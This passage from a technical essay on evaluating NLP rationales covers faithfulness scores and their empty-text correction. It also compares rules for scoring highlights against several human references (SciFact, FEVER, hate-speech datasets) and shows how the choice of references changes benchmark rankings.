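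The annotators' instructions did not predict the scores very well, though. Carton and colleagues expected low comprehensiveness for Movie Reviews because its original annotators did not have to mark everything. Yet the dataset had the second-highest comprehensiveness with RoBERTa, perhaps because ERASER's makers had collected more complete highlights for the test reviews.

The cause is harder to judge in a third example, where a man "sits" on a couch in one sentence and is "laying" on it in the other. The annotator marked those two verbs, and sufficiency was 0.002. Carton and colleagues attribute the score to the model's failure to learn that the verbs conflict. But the two verbs alone don't show that both sentences are about the same man, so missing context could also explain the score.

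### What a model predicts from an empty text

For a friendly WikiAttack comment, the right highlight is empty, because there is no attack to mark. One such highlight had a sufficiency of 0.971. The model predicted "no attack" even without any text, so any highlight would have seemed sufficient.

Carton and colleagues correct for this by measuring how much the whole text changes the prediction, compared with an empty one. Leaving aside their rule that keeps both scores between 0 and 1, the corrected versions are:

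corrected sufficiency = [p(r alone) − p(empty)] / [p(x) − p(empty)]

corrected comprehensiveness = [p(x) − p(x without r)] / [p(x) − p(empty)]

In the film review from the first section, the model gave "positive" a probability of 0.96 on the full text, 0.91 on {script, sharp} alone and 0.94 without those words. What these numbers mean depends on the prediction for an empty text:

| Probability of "positive" on an empty text | Corrected sufficiency | Corrected comprehensiveness |
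|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.31/0.36 = 0.86 | 0.02/0.36 = 0.06 |
| 0.90 | 0.01/0.06 = 0.17 | 0.02/0.06 = 0.33 |

In the first row, the two words account for most of the full review's effect on the model's prediction. In the second, they barely change what the model would have predicted without them.

The correction sharply lowered sufficiency for WikiAttack's harmless comments. It also removed the tendency for weaker models to score better, except for logistic regression on SST. That model often gave probabilities between 0.5 and 0.7, so removing words could not lower its confidence much. The five-of-six result therefore mostly reflects how the models behave without evidence, and it doesn't show that human rationales are less suited to better models.

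Even corrected scores should not be taken too literally. While RoBERTa was training on FEVER, sufficiency kept fluctuating after accuracy had settled.

### Redundancy inside a highlight

A highlight can also contain unnecessary words. To detect this, Carton and colleagues removed a growing share of the marked words at random, from none to all, and plotted how the two corrected scores fell.

| Sufficiency falls | Comprehensiveness falls | What this suggests about the marked words |
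|---|---|---|
| Slowly | Quickly | Redundant: several of them support the label separately |
| Slowly | Slowly | Irrelevant: many of them contribute nothing |
| Quickly | Slowly | Dependent: they only work together |
| Quickly | Quickly | Brief: there are few of them, and each one matters |

Suppose the highlight is {acting, superb, script, sharp} and we drop "superb". The highlight is still sufficient because it contains "sharp". But comprehensiveness falls, because "superb" is now in the unmarked text and supports the label by itself. With {sits, laying}, dropping either verb makes the highlight insufficient, and the dropped verb doesn't support the label in the unmarked text without the other.

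Highlights in Movie Reviews, WikiAttack and SST were redundant, while those in e-SNLI and MultiRC showed dependence. In FEVER both scores fell quickly, which Carton and colleagues call irrelevance, although their own scheme classifies that pattern as brevity.

The difference makes sense, because a reviewer may praise a film in five ways, any of which is reason enough, whereas a contradiction needs two things that conflict. If a highlight is redundant, any of several smaller ones could have been the reference. But the curves only detect redundancy among the marked words. If WikiAttack's annotators had marked just enough evidence, the alternatives would have been in the unmarked text, and the highlights would not have looked redundant.

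### Accuracy on the marked words alone

A rationale's sufficiency score gets worse when the model becomes less confident in its prediction, even if that prediction was wrong. Carton and colleagues therefore also measured RoBERTa's accuracy on the marked words alone, both after ordinary training on full texts and after retraining on rationales. On four of the six datasets, at least one of these versions was more accurate than RoBERTa was on the full text. Overall, the rationales worked well for FEVER, MultiRC and Movie Reviews, had mixed results for e-SNLI, and worked poorly for SST and WikiAttack.

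A follow-up, *What to Learn, and How* (Carton, Kanoria and Tan, 2021), tested a similar model, BERT, on three of the datasets. The table shows BERT's accuracy after ordinary training.

| Dataset | Full text | Human rationale alone |
|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | 68.1% | 73.9% |
| FEVER | 90.2% | 89.4% |
| e-SNLI | 89.7% | 73.9% |

Human rationales in MultiRC helped models by hiding distracting text. In one story, Susan invites five friends to a party, and their replies are then described one by one. A model that chose its own rationale got the number of friends wrong, but it answered correctly from the human rationale.

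The rationales improved BERT's accuracy on MultiRC overall but hurt it on some items. BERT answered wrongly from 26% of the rationales, and it would have got 27% of those items right with the full text. So the rationales changed about 7% of all answers from right to wrong, and must have changed about 13% from wrong to right to produce the overall gain.

Missing words did more damage than extra ones. On MultiRC, rationales kept their advantage over the full text until about 40% of their words were removed, and adding the same number of irrelevant words hurt much less. Token F1 weights precision and recall equally, so it doesn't reflect this difference.

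### Is the model at fault?

A low score on the marked words may be due to the model. A few isolated words are unlike the texts it was trained on, and it may not have learned the rule that makes them a good reason. The follow-up has direct evidence of the first problem. When Carton and colleagues replaced the unmarked words with a mask symbol instead of deleting them, BERT did worse on all three datasets, although the marked words were the same. The gap almost vanished once they trained BERT on both full texts and rationales.

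However, training on rationales can make them look too good. After such training, BERT was almost 100% accurate on e-SNLI rationales. The annotators had followed different marking rules for different labels, so the model could probably infer the label from which words were marked. Carton and colleagues suggest that the true value lies between the results with and without this training. For e-SNLI, that range is too wide to determine whether the marked words suffice. The benefit is more convincing for MultiRC, where rationales with the unmarked words deleted beat the full text both with and without this training.

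The objection also doesn't rule out missing context, because we can often see that context is missing by reading the highlight. In another FEVER item, the claim is that Legendary Entertainment is a subsidiary of Warner Bros. The human rationale omits the statement that Legendary belongs to the Wanda Group. The follow-up's best model included this statement in its own rationale and still gave the wrong answer, so the annotator and the model can both be at fault.

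The objection applies less to evidence of redundancy, since removing a short highlight leaves most of the text intact. Metzner, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability of clinical text classification models?*, studied cancer pathology reports in which specialists had marked the evidence for where the cancer started. The marks covered about 4% of a report. Training a model on reports without the marked words worked almost as well as training it on full reports, with 88.1% accuracy compared with 88.5%.

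A model trained only on the marked words reached 80.1%, which Metzner and colleagues take as a sign that the highlights lack information the model needs. But they tested all three models on full reports, and this one had trained on snippets averaging 14 words. The reports were about 550 words long, and that mismatch probably explains some of the gap.

### Highlights that misled readers

*UNIREX* (Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar test on people. Five annotators read 50 SST excerpts and guessed which label a model had predicted. They named the correct label 81.2% of the time (203 of 250 answers) with the reference rationale highlighted, and 92.0% of the time (230 of 250) with nothing highlighted.

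Readers could see the whole excerpt in both conditions, so this doesn't test whether the marked words are enough. It suggests that the highlights misled them. Chan and colleagues attribute the errors to the difference between the true label and the model's prediction, but in these two conditions they scored readers against the true label. A likelier cause is the algorithm that made the SST highlights. It could mark strong praise in a negative review, and a reader might then guess that the model had called the review positive. The result is therefore weak evidence against rationales that people mark themselves, but it shows that a "gold" rationale needs checking before it serves as a reference.

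### Newer and larger language models

Kamp and colleagues repeated the sufficiency test in 2025 with BERT and three newer models, all of them small. The results again depended on the model. When shown only the marked words, BERT generally lost confidence in the correct label, while ModernBERT tended to gain confidence. For hate-speech posts with several annotators, the words marked by at least one annotator were more sufficient than the words marked by all of them, in all four models. This fits the idea that annotators contribute different valid evidence, but the larger set also keeps more of the text, which could explain the result too.

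They argue that the score measures the influence of the surrounding words rather than the quality of the rationale. As evidence, they point out that the models were usually right about texts where the unmarked words mattered most. Part of this pattern follows from arithmetic, because confidence in the correct label can fall far only if it starts high.

In *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024) hid the human-marked words from large language models and counted how often the predicted label changed. They ran into the empty-text problem. On e-SNLI and FEVER, hiding the *whole* input changed fewer than 2% of the labels from Mistral and Llama 2, because these models gave nearly every input the same label. Fine-tuning on each task largely solved this. The table shows the results for Llama 3 after fine-tuning, including those on MedicalBios,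 where the task is to identify a medical occupation from a short biography.

| Dataset | Labels changed: human-marked words hidden | Same number of random words hidden | Everything hidden | First column as a share of the third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 51% | 28% | 81% | 63% |
| FEVER | 18% | 9% | 30% | 61% |
| MedicalBios | 22% | 1% | 73% | 30% |

The last column applies the idea behind the empty-text correction. The marked words account for most of the possible effect in the two tasks that compare texts, but less than a third in the biographies, where other words also reveal the occupation. Mistral and Llama 2 show the same contrast, with shares of 73% to 87% on the first two datasets and 17% to 28% on the biographies. So the 2020 pattern of greater redundancy when a model classifies a single text seems to hold. The evidence is limited because the models have at most 8 billion parameters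 and MedicalBios has only about 100 texts.

In eight of nine combinations of model and dataset, hiding the words people had marked also changed at least as many labels as hiding the words chosen by the model or by an attribution method. But with newer models, including Gemma 3 and Qwen3, Brandl and Eberle found that removing the words a model had chosen itself weakened its prediction at least as much as removing the human-marked ones. They used only texts that the model had classified correctly, and removed the most influential words first, so the two studies aren't directly comparable. In long news articles, the model's confidence sometimes fell and then recovered as more words were removed, perhaps because the deletions changed the meaning of the remaining evidence.

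These two studies remove the marked words, so they don't show whether those words are enough by themselves. Testing that in a large language model is harder because the model may already know the answer. Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, gave three commercial models more than 120,000 prompts each and found that they relied on memory when a text lacked the relevant evidence. A model that remembers when *No Way Out* came out could confirm the date even if the highlight never names the album, and the incomplete rationale would pass the test. Asking about the claim without any evidence would show how much of the answer comes from memory.

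## Ways to score a rationale against several references

A researcher who has collected several valid rationales for one item still has to turn them into a score. In the film review, the model's highlight {script, sharp} can score anywhere from 0.5 to 1, depending only on how the researcher combines the marks of annotators A, B and C.

### Six scoring rules

In these formulas, M is the set of words the model marks, R₁ to Rₙ are the references, F1 is token F1, and w(t) is the share of annotators who marked word t.

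| Rule | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average | [F1(M, R₁) + … + F1(M, Rₙ)] / n | How well does the rationale agree with annotators in general? |
| Best match | The largest of F1(M, R₁), …, F1(M, Rₙ) | Does it agree with at least one annotator? |
| Majority vote | F1(M, all words with w(t) ≥ 0.5) | Does it match the words that at least half the annotators marked? |
| Union | F1(M, R₁ ∪ … ∪ Rₙ) | Does it match everything that anyone marked? |
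| Word weights | 2 × (sum of w(t) over M) / (size of M + sum of w(t) over the whole text) | Does it favour the words that more annotators marked? |
| Containment | 1 if M includes all of some Rᵢ, otherwise 0 | Does it include at least one complete reference? |

The word-weight formula is one simple way to extend token F1 to graded references. In the film review, "superb" and "sharp" each have a weight of 2/3, and "acting" and "script" each have 1/3. The majority rationale is therefore {superb, sharp}, which is also C's highlight. The next table gives the scores for the model's rationale and three others.

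| Rationale | Average | Best match | Majority | Union | Weights | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {script, sharp} (the model's) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 1 |
| {acting, script} | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
| {acting, superb, script, sharp} | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 |
| All nine words | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.36 | 1 |

Only best match and containment give full marks to the model, which marked exactly what B did. *A Dataset of Information-Seeking Questions and Answers Anchored in Research Papers* (Dasigi, Lo and colleagues, 2021) uses best match to score the paragraphs a system selects as evidence for its answer. Best match compares a rationale with one whole reference at a time, so a rationale can't get full marks by combining half of A's reason with half of B's.

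The average lacks this protection. No rationale can average more than 0.67 in this example, because the annotators disagree. {acting, script} contains no praise, but if A and B were the only annotators, it would average 0.5, the same as A's or B's own highlight. Word weights have the same weakness, because they record how many people marked each word but not which words each person marked together. When all the references are the same length, as they are here, the two rules always give the same score.

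Muscato and colleagues use graded references like these and call them soft rationales. They class AUPRC as a soft metric, but only the model's scores can be graded, and each word in the reference must still be either marked or unmarked.

The result of a majority vote can depend on how ties are handled. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) keeps a word if at least 50% of the annotators who gave a rationale marked it. With two annotators, this keeps every word that either of them marked, so the "majority" rationale is really the union. Requiring *more* than 50% would give the intersection, which is empty for A and B. The 50% rule can also give the union when one of three annotators gives no rationale, so a single dataset can contain true majorities for some items and unions for others.

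Scoring against the union penalises anyone who gives only one of several reasons. A, B and C would each get 0.67 against the union of their own marks, and so would {acting, script}. Kamp and colleagues prefer the union to the marks of a single annotator who may be too strict, on the grounds that models do better with the extra words in the input. That doesn't make the union a good standard for judging one person's or model's reason.

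Containment avoids these problems but doesn't penalize extra words. A model that marks the whole review as its rationale includes every reference and gets a perfect score without selecting anything. The rule needs a length limit or a second score for precision.

### SciFact: one complete reason is enough

The SciFact dataset combines containment with both of these safeguards. Wadden, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fact or Fiction*, collected 1,409 scientific claims and asked annotators with relevant training whether the abstracts of cited papers support or refute them. For each abstract with evidence, the annotators had to identify every rationale, defined as a minimal collection of sentences from which a domain expert could reasonably infer the verdict. The expert may read these sentences in the context of the abstract, so a rationale can include a sentence about "it" without the sentence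 that explains what "it" refers to.

SciFact is an example of a dataset with set-valued references, meaning that a claim-abstract pair can have several rationales, each of which annotators accept as valid on its own. Of the 995 pairs with evidence, 552 have one rationale, 290 have two and 153 have three.

Pradeep, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Scientific Claim Verification with VERT5ERINI*, write the two scoring rules compactly. If S is the set of sentences the system selects:

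an abstract counts if R ⊆ S for some reference rationale R

a sentence s counts if s ∈ R and R ⊆ S for some reference rationale R

The full versions of both scores also require the right verdict. For the abstract score, the system may select at most three sentences. The sentence score has no limit, but every extra sentence lowers precision.

Suppose an abstract has two rationales. Sentence 2 is enough by itself, while sentences 5 and 6 are enough only together. If the system gets the verdict right, these are its scores for this one abstract:

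| Sentences selected | Does the abstract count? | Sentences that count | Precision | Recall | Sentence F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Yes | 2 | 1 | 1/3 | 0.5 |
| 5 | No | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5, 6 | Yes | 5, 6 | 1 | 2/3 | 0.8 |
| 2, 5 | Yes | 2 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0.4 |
| 1, 2, 3 | Yes | 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.33 |
| 2, 5, 6 | Yes | 2, 5, 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Either reason is enough for full marks on the abstract score, but the sentence score requires both. The union also requires both, but unlike the union, the sentence score gives no credit for part of a reason. Applied to the words of the film review, the sentence rule would give {acting, script} a score of 0, where the union gives 0.67. A system that picks sentence 2 has given a perfectly good reason, so its sentence F1 of 0.5 doesn't mean that the reason is half wrong.

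The condition about complete rationales affects few cases, because about 94% of SciFact's rationales are a single sentence. The dataset also doesn't allow rationales to overlap, which rules out some real alternatives. *Minimal Evidence Group Identification for Claim Verification* (2024) gives an example in which passages 1 and 2 together support a claim, and so do passages 2 and 3. The two sufficient reasons for Greg's college admission overlap in the same way. The scoring rules would work with overlapping rationales, so this is a limit of the annotations.

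### FEVER: alternative sets of evidence

SciFact's abstract score follows *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), a dataset of 185,445 claims that annotators checked against Wikipedia. Different pieces of evidence may support a claim equally well, so *FEVER* requires a system to find only one complete set. To get credit for the claim that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous US county, for example, a system must find both a sentence that places the riots in Los Angeles County and one that describes that county as the most populous.

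Systems may submit up to five sentences per claim, and the main score, the FEVER score, does not penalise the unnecessary ones. In *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (2018), Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues report the results of a competition between 23 teams. These three were among the top four:

| Team | Evidence precision | Evidence recall | Evidence F1 | Correct verdicts | FEVER score |
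|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNC-NLP | 42.3% | 70.9% | 53.0% | 68.2% | 64.2% |
| UCL Machine Reading Group | 22.2% | 82.8% | 35.0% | 67.6% | 62.5% |
| Papelo | 92.2% | 50.0% | 64.9% | 61.1% | 57.4% |

UCL came second by FEVER score, although nearly four fifths of the sentences it selected were not in the reference evidence. By evidence F1, it would have been 12th of the 24 entries, including a baseline, and Papelo would have been first. UCL also got more verdicts right than Papelo, so the extra sentences don't explain the whole difference in their FEVER scores. But the FEVER score doesn't reflect that someone who wants a short, readable rationale would probably prefer Papelo's system.

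### The penalty for having few references

All of these rules depend on which reasons the annotators happened to give. Suppose an answer has k valid reasons, all equally common, and the model gives one of them. A single reference gives a different reason with probability 1 − 1/k. If m annotators respond independently, they all give different reasons from the model's with probability (1 − 1/k)^m. Therefore:

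probability of a match = 1 − (1 − 1/k)^m

With four valid reasons, a model that always gives a valid one would match a single reference 25% of the time, at least one of three references 58% of the time, and at least one of ten 94% of the time. Token F1 penalizes mismatches somewhat less because different reasons can share words.

The formula also shows why it helps to ask for *different* reasons. Three distinct references cover three of the four reasons, so the model's rationale matches one of them with probability 0.75, compared with 0.58 for three independent references. Annotators who share a habit or a rule are not independent, and ten of them may all give the same reason.

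Reasons are rarely equally common. If reason j has probability pⱼ, a model that gives it matches at least one of m independent references with probability 1 − (1 − pⱼ)^m. If 70% of people give one reason and three other valid reasons account for 10% each, the probability of a match is 1 − 0.3^m for the common reason and 1 − 0.9^m for each of the others.

| References | Match for the common reason | Match for one of the rarer reasons | Average for a model that varies its reasons as people do |
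|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.90 |

With three references, a model that always gives the common reason scores 0.97, while one that varies its reasons exactly as people do scores 0.76. A model therefore scores higher by being less varied than people, even though its reasons are valid either way.

Choshen and Abend (2018), in *Inherent Biases in Reference-based Evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction and Text Simplification*, found a similar incentive in grammar correction. They define coverage as the probability that the reference set includes a correction sampled from the ones people would give. When coverage is low, a system can score better by leaving a mistake alone than by making a valid correction that the references lack. They found that existing systems did make far fewer changes than people.

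They also used crowdworkers' corrections of 52 short sentences by language learners to estimate how many valid corrections a sentence has. The estimated average was over 1,300, most of them rare. Even with 20 references per sentence, a perfect system would exactly match one of them only about half the time.

Rationales probably vary less than sentence corrections do. Independent edits to a sentence can combine into many possible corrections, whereas most labels have only a few distinct reasons. But if highlights are compared exactly, each choice to include or omit a word like "the" or "is" creates another variant, and the number of references needed could grow quickly. It makes more sense to group highlights that express the same reason before counting them.

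They also asked other people to judge the corrections, and these judges found even the rarest ones valid 78% of the time. A correction's frequency made little difference to its validity. If the same is true of rationales, a reason that only one annotator gives is unusual but probably not wrong, and discarding such reasons by majority vote would defeat much of the purpose of a set-valued reference.

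### Unequal numbers of references

Adding references can only raise a best-match score or leave it unchanged. For the model's rationale {script, sharp}, the average best match is 0.5 over the three possible single references, 0.83 over the three possible pairs, and 1 with all three. The rationale is the same in each case, so best-match scores are not comparable between items with different numbers of references.

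*Unveiling Fine-Grained Visual Traces* (2026) introduces StepSTEM, a set of 283 graduate-level science and engineering problems that require both text and images. It compares a model's written reasoning with each reference solution separately and keeps the best score. Experts accepted alternative solutions only if they were substantially different, which is a good way to collect references. But only 72 problems have a second solution, and 14 of these have a third. In engineering, 31% of the problems have more than one solution, compared with 3% in mathematics. If a model's reasoning scores higher in engineering than in mathematics, part of the difference may come from the additional solutions.

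The same applies to comparisons between datasets. *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification* (2026) uses three fact-checking datasets and reports an average of 2.1 evidence sets per claim in its FEVER data, 1.0 in HoVer and 4.9 in WiCE. The number of references can also differ within a dataset. Of the questions that Dasigi and colleagues collected, 98% of those in the test set have several references, but only 74% of those in the validation set do.

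One remedy is to use the same number of references for every item. If some items have three references and others have five, one can score a rationale for a five-reference item against every group of three and average the results. *CoQA* (2018), a question-answering benchmark with four human answers per test question, scores models against groups of three because each human answer can be compared only with the other three. This removes the advantage of having more references, but it doesn't account for some questions having one valid reason and others having ten.

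### Incomplete and overly generous sets

A set of references can be incomplete even if the annotators were careful. Thorne and colleagues asked expert annotators to search all of Wikipedia, without a time limit, for evidence about 1% of FEVER's claims. Compared with the experts' evidence, the regular annotations had 95.4% precision but only 72.4% recall. For the claim "Akshay Kumar is an actor", one expert added 34 sentences, most of them about films he had appeared in. Thorne and colleagues conclude that complete annotation is not feasible, and recommend that people check evidence that the automatic score marks as wrong.

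After the competition, volunteers checked evidence that the systems had submitted for 618 claims and found 308 new valid sets, of which 280 were single sentences. That is about one new set for every two claims, but this rate overstates the problem for a typical claim. Thorne and colleagues had mainly chosen claims that many systems got wrong, and missing evidence was one reason for those errors.

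Checking unmatched rationales by hand is probably the best remedy, but it has to be repeated for each new system. A simple automatic substitute in document search is to accept any page that contains the text of the answer. However, *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) found that for 46% of its questions, none of the pages with evidence contain the answer's exact wording.

Akhtar, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos (2026), in *Ev2R*, instead combine a comparison with the reference and a test of whether the evidence leads to the right verdict:

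score = 0.5 × F1 against the reference + 0.5 × probability of the correct verdict given the evidence

A language model compares the facts in the two pieces of evidence to compute F1, which makes up half of the score, and a separate classifier estimates the verdict probability, which makes up the other half. Akhtar and colleagues give the example of a claim that Dr. Fauci advised against wearing masks outdoors in a recent press statement. One could refute it by showing that someone else was speaking or that the content of the statement is incorrect. If the reference contains only one of these refutations and the system finds the other, F1 may be 0, but a verdict probability of 0.9 would still give a score of 0.45.

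Akhtar and colleagues found that the combined score agreed better with human ratings than earlier measures did. But 0.45 is still a low score for a valid rationale. Evidence that half matches the reference (F1 of 0.5) and gives the correct verdict a probability of only 0.4 would also score 0.45. Reporting the two components separately would distinguish these cases.

Adding references also makes it more likely that at least one of them is bad. In VariErr NLI, 17.2% of the explanations were rejected by most peers. At that rate, if errors are independent, the chance of including at least one bad explanation is 43% for a set of three and 85% for a set of ten. Under best match or containment, a model that repeats a bad explanation from the set gets full marks.

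Dasigi and colleagues checked the answers to 100 questions that several annotators had answered. At least one answer was correct for 98 of the questions, so a correct system would nearly always have a correct reference to match. But 24% of the answers were wrong, and best match would reward a system for giving any of them. Averaging limits the damage from one bad reference, but it also penalises good reasons that few people give. It is better to remove bad references first, as the second round of VariErr NLI did, and then use best match.

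### When one reference is enough

A single reference is adequate if the evidence is unique, annotators are told to mark all of it, and they agree on what it is. The Rodney King claim could meet these conditions in a short text that states each of the two facts only once. Every sufficient rationale would then have to include both sentences, and a system that left one out should lose points.

If the evidence is redundant, asking annotators to mark all of it can still produce one stable reference, but the model must also be asked to mark all of it. Wiegreffe and Marasović warn against using highlights of only some of the evidence to judge models that must mark all of it. It is just as unfair to use highlights of all the evidence to judge models that only have to mark some.

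They also recommend checking whether a highlight can justify the label at all. Highlights are unsuitable for testing a label such as "no attack", however many references there are, but a written explanation could at least say that the comment contains no insults.

A researcher can test whether annotators agree by collecting additional rationales for part of the data. Wadden and colleagues had 232 claim-abstract pairs annotated again and got a kappa of 0.71 for the selected sentences, far above the 0.24 for the two legal experts. Such agreement would partly reassure a researcher who has one reference for each remaining item.

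However, instructions can also produce high agreement. Dasigi and colleagues told annotators who found several equally adequate paragraphs to choose the one that came first in the paper. Annotators who follow this rule will agree even when a later paragraph is just as good, and a system that selects the later paragraph will be marked wrong. A researcher would notice this only by asking at least some annotators to list every adequate paragraph.

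## Benchmark experiments: what changes when there is more than one reference

Changing the reference can move one rationale's score from 0 to 1, as in the film review. Anyone comparing systems also needs to know whether changing the reference affects which system scores higher, and whether adding references brings automatic scores closer to human judgement. The most direct test on rationales is in hate-speech detection. Most of the evidence on how many references are enough comes from text generation, where systems write summaries, replies or questions, so it applies to rationales only by analogy.

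### Hate speech: majority, union and graded highlights

Muscato and colleagues trained classifiers on majority, union and graded versions of the human highlights in HateXplain and HateBRXplain. They conclude that "softer" versions generally do better, and they count the union and even randomly sampled words as softer than the majority.

The table shows results for one of the paper's two training methods, supervised rational attention (SRA). Attention heads are parts of a network that assign a weight to every word. SRA trains one head to put its weight on the words people marked, while the network as a whole learns to predict the label. That head's weights then serve as the model's rationale.

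| Highlights used in training | HateXplain: IOU F1 | Token F1 | AUPRC | HateBRXplain: IOU F1 | Token F1 | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 0.539 | 0.651 | 0.753 | 0.716 | 0.745 | 0.831 |
| Union | 0.484 | 0.612 | 0.764 | 0.321 | 0.556 | 0.763 |
| Randomly sampled words | 0.557 | 0.635 | 0.681 | 0.373 | 0.535 | 0.694 |
| Graded, "soft loss" | 0.372 | 0.474 | 0.725 | 0.105 | 0.322 | 0.663 |
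| Graded, KL divergence | 0.530 | 0.681 | 0.798 | 0.429 | 0.655 | 0.814 |

On HateXplain, the better of the graded versions beats the majority version on token F1 (0.681 against 0.651) and AUPRC. On HateBRXplain, the majority version leads on all three measures, with an IOU F1 of 0.716 against 0.429. Their other training method, which first has the network fill in hidden parts of a highlight, gives equally mixed results. Across both methods, both datasets and all three measures, graded highlights beat the majority in 5 of 12 comparisons, even when we pick the better graded version each time. Their own table therefore doesn't support the general conclusion for agreement with human highlights.

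The wide lead on HateBRXplain also needs some caution. The dataset has two annotators, so a majority highlight that differs from the union presumably contains only the words both marked, which may be the easiest to predict. IOU F1 can also exaggerate small differences because it uses a threshold. The gap is smaller on token F1, at 0.745 against 0.655.

The two graded versions differ from each other by much more than that. They use different formulas for the mismatch between the annotators' weights q and the model's attention a. "Soft loss" is apparently cross-entropy, and the other is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

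cross-entropy = −sum of q(t) log a(t)

KL divergence = sum of q(t) log [q(t) / a(t)] = cross-entropy + sum of q(t) log q(t)

The last term depends only on the annotators, so training can't change it. If both versions normalise the weights in the same way, they should produce nearly the same model. Yet their token F1 differs by 0.21 on HateXplain and 0.33 on HateBRXplain. Implementation details or chance can evidently change the score that much, which makes a lead of 0.03 hard to interpret.

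Muscato and colleagues used a single random seed, so we can't tell how much of this is chance. Their significance tests compare one metric with another, not graded training with majority training. The graded versions also learned from graded labels, so we can't separate the effect of the highlights from that of the labels. It's also unclear whether they scored every version against the same reference. If they scored each model against the type of highlight it had learned from, the rows of the table aren't comparable.

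The model trained on randomly sampled words has the best IOU F1 on HateXplain, 0.557. The paper doesn't specify whether the words were sampled from the whole post or only from those that somebody had marked. Sampling from marked words seems more likely, because a model trained on arbitrary words should not agree so well with people.

A high score here, whatever the training data, shows that one attention head has learned to imitate annotators, not that the network used the words this head attends to when choosing the label. Muscato and colleagues acknowledge that attention may not reflect a model's reasoning.

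They also compare two models on the HateXplain post that attacks supporters of immigration. The majority-trained model marked the six words that at least two of the three annotators had marked, and one annotator had marked exactly those six. The graded model marked all nine words that any annotator had marked, which they take as a sign that it captures the diversity of rationales better. But its highlight doesn't match any single annotator's, and its average IOU with the three is 0.70, compared with 0.80 for the majority-trained model.

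### Worked solutions to science problems

StepSTEM, the benchmark from *Unveiling Fine-Grained Visual Traces*, keeps different lines of reasoning separate by scoring each response against the reference solution it matches best. One problem asks for the angular momentum of two masses rotating about a point. One reference solution calculates it mass by mass, and the other uses the inertia tensor, a matrix that describes how the mass is distributed. GPT-5.4 with an image generator worked mass by mass and scored 0.65, while Gemini 3.1 Pro used the inertia tensor and scored 0.70. Both got the right answer, but with only one reference, one of them would probably have lost points for its choice of method.

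The paper reports that a solution's score can differ substantially between references, but it shows the size of these gaps only in a chart. The effect on the benchmark average is limited because only about a quarter of the problems have more than one reference solution. If the extra references raised the score by 20 points on each of those problems, the average would rise by about 5.

Adding more references would not fix a penalty that comes from a convention they all share. StepSTEM's reference solutions combine text with images, so a model that produces no images gets no credit for the visual steps. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which write only text, had the highest accuracy in the study on problems with a text answer (38.29%), but their reasoning scored only about 38 out of 100. GPT-5.4 with an image generator solved fewer of these problems (33.21%), but its reasoning scored 71.52.

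Three experts also scored solutions to 20 problems, and their scores broadly followed the automatic ones. But the experts were also counting how many steps of a reference each solution covered, so the agreement between the two sets of scores doesn't show that the benchmark would accept a valid solution that no reference contains.

### How stable are system rankings?

*References Matter* (2025) measured how much the choice of reference affects the ranking of summarization systems. One of its datasets, SummEval, has 100 news articles with 11 human summaries each. The study picked one summary per article at random, ranked 20 systems by their scores against those summaries, and repeated this 100 times. It then compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. Without ties, the share of system pairs that two rankings put in the same order is (1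 + tau)/2.

| Measure | What it compares | Average tau | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Shared words and phrases | 0.38 | 69% |
| ROUGE-1 | Shared words | 0.51 | 76% |
| BERTScore | Meaning, using a language model | 0.79 | 90% |
| BLEURT | Meaning, using a model trained on human ratings | 0.86 | 93% |

Switching between two equally legitimate sets of references reverses the BLEU order of nearly a third of the pairs. A paper that reports a BLEU ranking based on single references could easily have reached a different conclusion using another writer's summaries as the references.

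The problem is worse on some datasets than others. On DUC2004, where summaries have at most 75 characters, average tau was above 0.7 for every measure. On GUMSum, which covers 12 genres, BERTScore's average tau was only 0.17, though with just four systems, a single swap in the ranking changes tau a lot.

Adding references generally made the rankings more stable. On SummEval, ROUGE with best match needed five to ten references to become as stable as BERTScore with one. Averaging over the references gave more stable rankings than best match did, especially with larger sets, although it still penalises valid but unusual reasons.

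### When do extra references improve agreement with people?

Rankings can be stable but wrong, so researchers also check whether scores agree with human ratings. In *Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References*, Gupta, Mehri and colleagues (2019) had crowdworkers write four more replies at each of 6,740 points in everyday conversations. In *Evaluation of Question Generation Needs More References*, Oh, Go and colleagues (2023) used language models to paraphrase a reference quiz question up to 20 times. In *SQuALITY*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2022) hired writers to provide four answers to each question about science-fiction stories. All three studies scored each output against the reference it matched best.

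| Study | What systems write | Extra references | Agreement with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | Replies in a conversation | Different replies, written by people | Rises sharply up to 3–5 references and levels off at about 8 |
| Oh and colleagues | Quiz questions | Paraphrases of one question, written by a model | Rises and levels off at about 5 |
| Wang and colleagues | Long answers about a story | Different answers, written by people | No substantial change |
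| *References Matter*, SummEval | News summaries | Different summaries, written by people | Rises |
| *References Matter*, GUMSum | One-sentence summaries | Different summaries, written by people | No change or slightly lower |

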